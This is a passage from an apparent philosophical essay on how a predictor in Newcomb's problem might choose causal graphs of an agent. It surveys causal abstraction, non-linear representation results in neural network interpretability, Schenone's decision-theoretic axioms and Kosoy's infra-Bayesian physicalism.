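One could object that the fork agent's b isn't a belief. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss three conditions for an internal state to represent something in a task. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent it. In the fork agent, b carries information about the box, but she doesn't use it to choose. By this test, b doesn't represent the box in the task of choosing, although it may in the task of answering questions. If Omega accepts the test, it should look for another variable to edit, but it has to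 know the graph before it can apply the test.

### Where the agent ends

We can edit an agent's inputs without knowing what is inside her, but we first have to decide what counts as inside. Suppose she writes down what she sees in a notebook and rereads it before choosing. If the notebook is part of her, Omega might show her a full box while her notes still read "empty", and she might become suspicious. If the notebook is part of her surroundings, Omega has to work out what she would have written and change the notes too. Omega's forecast of what she would do on seeing a full box can therefore depend on where we draw the boundary.

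*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler physical example using a 1,000-ohm resistor in two circuits. In the first, a supply holds the voltage across the resistor at 1 volt, so a current of 1 milliamp flows. In the second, a source holds the current at 1 milliamp, so the voltage is 1 volt. The readings are identical, but they differ if we swap in a 2,000-ohm resistor. The first circuit then has 1 volt and half a milliamp, while the second has 2 volts and 1 milliamp. Whether voltage causes current or current causes voltage therefore depends on the supply, not on the resistor alone.

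We can settle the question for the circuits by swapping the resistor. A commenter objected that this explains counterfactuals in terms of what we can do, which is itself a counterfactual. The post's writer agreed that counterfactuals are part of our description of the world, but thought that a useful description must fit the world closely, which leaves much less freedom in choosing one than this suggests.

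### When one graph correctly simplifies another

A brain has far too many parts for Omega to include each one in its graph. Omega needs a simpler graph that still gives correct answers about edits, and the theory of *causal abstraction* defines when a graph does this. The usual definition comes from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's 2019 work. Geiger and colleagues use a version of it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation.

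Let L be a detailed causal model and H a simpler one. An *alignment* between them has two parts:

1. Each variable Z in H gets its own group of variables in L, and no two groups overlap. Some variables in L may be left over.
2. For each Z, a function turns the values of its group into a value of Z. Every value of Z must come from at least one setting of the group.

Together, these functions give a map τ from states of L to states of H. They also give a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, so that setting a whole group in L corresponds to setting Z in H. H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if, for every such intervention i,

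τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where "Run" means solving the model's equations. In other words, we get the same result whether we edit the detailed system and then simplify, or simplify first and then make the corresponding edit. The rock fails this test under Putnam's grouping, because we have no reason to expect its states to follow the automaton's table after an edit.

The definition is strict about whether the models agree under edits, but more than one simple model can pass. Suppose that we look more closely at the fork agent and find a second internal signal, m, on the path from what she sees to what she does:

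- b = x
- m = x
- a = m

Both signals come on exactly when she sees a full box, but one drives what she says and the other drives what she does. Suppose we want a model with only three variables, for what she sees, believes and does.

| Signal aligned with "belief" | Signal left over | Simple model | Action if Omega sets the belief to 1 while the box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | m | Fork | Takes one box |
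| m | b | Chain | Takes both boxes |

Both simple models are constructive abstractions of this agent, and each is right about every edit it describes. Anyone can check the physical facts, which are that setting b leaves her action unchanged and setting m changes it. The models differ in which of these edits they treat as the meaning of "suppose she believed that the box was full". The choice depends on whether we judge beliefs by what people say, in which case we pick b, or by what they do, in which case we pick m.

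*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that agreement between two models under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the detailed system each high-level variable sits, so the alignment has to specify this.

### Redrawing the variables first

An artificial neural network usually spreads a single idea over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several ideas. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation* before the grouping. A translation replaces the original variables with new ones that contain exactly the same information, just as one can describe a position on a map by its distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

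They illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. One circuit judges each pair and then compares the judgements. Another circuit judges the first pair but never uses the result, and calculates the answer directly from all four objects.

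The second circuit resembles the fork agent because it contains a judgement that has no effect on the answer, but it still translates into the first circuit. It has no judgement about the second pair, so we define one as "the judgement about the first pair equals the final answer", which is correct whenever the circuit runs normally. To set the first judgement to "same" in the translated circuit, we set the unused judgement to "same" in the original circuit and rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

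Many people would say the second circuit doesn't really work by comparing two judgements. Geiger and colleagues accept that it implements the first circuit in a minimal sense, because the translation gives us complete control over it, but they don't think every such implementation explains how a system works.

### Unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on translation, the test becomes trivial. If a network meets five assumptions, *any* algorithm for its task is an abstraction of it in the sense that researchers use in practice, which considers only edits that copy values from runs on other inputs. The assumptions are:

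- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can extract any value an algorithm would calculate from that input. If every output is reachable, the translation can also match each edit to a pattern of activity that produces the output the algorithm would give after that edit.

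The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so the researchers also tried to find such translations by training. In the standard test they used, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity that supposedly holds a variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The score is the percentage of correct outputs.

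The first network had three layers and learned the task with two pairs. When translations could only rotate each layer, like turning the axes of a map, the algorithm that judges both pairs fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse. With flexible non-linear translations, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible translation scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random settings.

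They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models read a sentence about two people, one of whom gave something to the other, and had to name the recipient. Only the two larger models learned to do this, yet the researchers could align their algorithm with models of every size, and the fit was perfect for models whose parameters were random. The largest model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

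These results go beyond the theorem, since a random network doesn't solve the task. But one of the three algorithms for the first task stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, which the researchers attributed to their translations not being flexible enough. A translation trained on sentences with one set of names also scored low on sentences with other names. A translation that has learned particular names doesn't show that the model uses a general method for naming people.

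### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list the competing explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated as "at least one input is 1, and they aren't both 1", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". These methods use different intermediate steps, so an edit to "both inputs are 1" makes sense only for the first.

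The researchers searched in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those parts as a logical operation. They found 85 parts, with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to edits exactly as the steps of one of the algorithms should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

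They repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the first kind of search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

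The first search's larger totals matter less to Omega than their size suggests, because a part of the network that can perform the task alone may not be the part that performs it when the rest is present. The second search edits the network with all its parts in place, which is closer to what Omega would do. It still found perfect matches for different algorithms in a network with only six hidden neurons.

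Neither study discusses Newcomb's problem, so the conclusions about Omega here are inferences. Two explanations that both pass the test perfectly must agree about the output after any physical edit that both describe, but they disagree, as with the signals b and m, about which physical edit corresponds to a supposition such as "she believed the box was full". Omega doesn't need any of these explanations if it forecasts by showing the network another input. It also doesn't need them if it copies a complete layer of activity from a run on that other input, provided nothing bypasses the layer, because everything after the layer then happens as it would have with the other input.

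### Limits on the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem then no longer applies, and rotations often fit trained networks much better than random networks. But this restriction is justified only if networks store information in that simple way, and there is evidence that some don't. Allowing more complicated translations risks making the test trivial again. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated the translations may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

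A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that even simple translations can go wrong. Its opening thought experiment takes a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and adds one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect what the model writes.

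We can also describe the model's activity with a new variable that is an equal mixture of this unused neuron and the direction of activity that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man carries over the difference in gender. Because of the mixture, it also shifts the activity that controls the verb, which can make the verb plural. In terms of the two agents, the translation has made a fork look like a chain, because by the usual test the model now seems to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it doesn't.

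Suppose a model has one direction of activity that separates two kinds of input clearly enough, and another that controls some output. A linear translation can then provably connect the two directions, even if the model does not connect them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

They also found such connections in real models. In one experiment, they trained a translation to make a model's verbs plural for women and singular for men, and it worked. In another, they studied how a language model with 8 billion parameters adds two-digit numbers. Other researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying a one, and rotations had failed to find this variable. A slightly more flexible translation found something that passed the test. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers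 deleted the part of the model's activity that this variable occupied, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly seemed to need it. (They caution that a model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.)

Omega could use the same check on an internal edit. If deleting the supposed belief makes no difference to what the agent does, the belief probably plays no part in her choice. In the fork agent, b would fail this check. The check doesn't help Omega choose among several variables that pass, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a given pair of detailed and simple models, the alignment isn't unique.

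Another way to restore uniqueness is to assume more about the system. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can find a causal abstraction without anyone proposing the simple model first. The proof relies on a "low-rank" assumption, which suits systems where many small parts, such as genes or neurons, do similar jobs. If an agent's brain satisfied the assumption, Omega could use this algorithm to choose its variables. But an account meant to work for *any* agent can't rely on this assumption.

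### Judging a graph by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem. In their view, it shows how, at least in principle, to control any suitable network using any suitable algorithm. But we usually also want an explanation to predict what the system will do in new situations or after further learning. For example, a child who really solves the task by judging two pairs should still solve it when arrows replace the pictures of faces. A translation that fits only the examples we trained it on gives us no reason to expect success on new ones.

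This is a sensible way to choose between graphs, and it would rule out the translation that worked only for familiar names. It also suits Omega, who has to predict responses to inputs the agent may never have received. But most of the predictions it checks are about responses to inputs, and the chain and fork agents respond identically to every input. Omega can't distinguish them with tests of that kind, but might by observing how they learn. If someone persuaded each agent that full boxes are often fakes, the chain agent's choices might change while the fork agent's stayed the same.

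The graph that explains an agent best may not be the one that predicts her best. Suppose an agent correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that she always calls the same. A graph that includes the exception fits her perfectly. A simpler graph without it fits less well, but it lets us say that she has made a *mistake* about that pair. Geiger and colleagues think that the simpler graph may explain her better. Omega, though, should use the graph with the exception if that pair might come up, because it wants to know what she will do.

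The post about resistors suggests choosing variables by which questions they make easy to answer. A few numbers for each component are enough to answer any question about the voltages and currents in a circuit. Questions about one voltage, one component's mass, and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three would each need unrelated information. So a circuit has natural groups of questions, and these lead to natural models. Omega's question about a full box belongs to a natural group, with other questions about what the agent would do on seeing various things. That gives Omega a reason to choose a model of the agent's responses to inputs, but it doesn't determine what Omega should change when the question is about a belief.

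### A unique graph from one person's preferences

In *Causality*, the economist Pablo Schenone (2017) imagines the person who draws the graph as a decision-maker. She first chooses which variables to set, and to what values, and then bets on the others. In his example, the variables are ability, education and lifetime earnings.

Education counts as a cause of earnings for her if two interventions exist that meet these conditions:

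1. They set education to different levels, such as a college degree and a PhD.
2. Neither sets earnings.
3. They set every other variable to the same value.
4. Her beliefs about earnings, as her bets reveal them, differ between the two.

Correlations alone wouldn't identify her graph. If education and earnings are unrelated among people of equal ability, the data fit equally well whether ability causes both or education causes ability, which then causes earnings. Her bets after an intervention on education distinguish the two graphs, because education affects earnings only in the second.

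Schenone then gives axioms for her preferences. One requires the variables to be logically independent, and two others together imply that a variable's causes are the closest sources of information about it. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, exactly one graph represents them. That graph has an arrow from one variable to another if and only if she treats the first as a cause of the second.

In the two-agent example, this would give Omega a single graph. If Omega would bet differently on a when b is set to 1 than when b is set to 0, with x held at 0, its graph has an arrow from b to a. But this graph describes what Omega believes about the agent. Another predictor could satisfy the same axioms, expect b to have no effect, and so have a different graph. Each predictor would have a unique graph, but at most one of the two graphs would be right about the agent. To find out whether either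 is right, someone has to set b and see what she does.

The axioms also don't determine which variables to use. Suppose all predictors know everything about the agent with two signals. They will agree on a graph in which x affects b and m, and only m directly affects a. They can still disagree about whether to set b or m when asked what the agent would do if she believed the box was full.

### Which computations a world runs

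Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) proposes a rule for deciding which computations are running in a physical world. Her agent begins with beliefs about physics, the outputs of programs, and how the two are connected. An operation called the *bridge transform* turns these into beliefs about which programs the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the program's output couldn't have been different without some physical fact being different too. The state of a rock is compatible with any result that a chess program might give, so the rock doesn't run the chess program, however we group its states.

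The rule seems to handle some earlier difficulties well. Under it, both of MacAskill's calculators run the addition, whatever the minus sign means. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's program runs on the input "full" in her world even if she sees an empty box, because Omega has run it on that input.

This is more useful for the agent's question than for Omega's. She could use it to work out which parts of the world depend on her program, and so where to draw the arrows from her algorithm node. But in this example, the computation counts as running partly because Omega has already decided to forecast by giving her program the input "full". The rule doesn't determine whether Omega should make that edit or edit a belief instead. The answer also depends on the agent's starting beliefs about how physics and programs are connected, so two agents with different starting beliefs could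 disagree about what the same brain computes.
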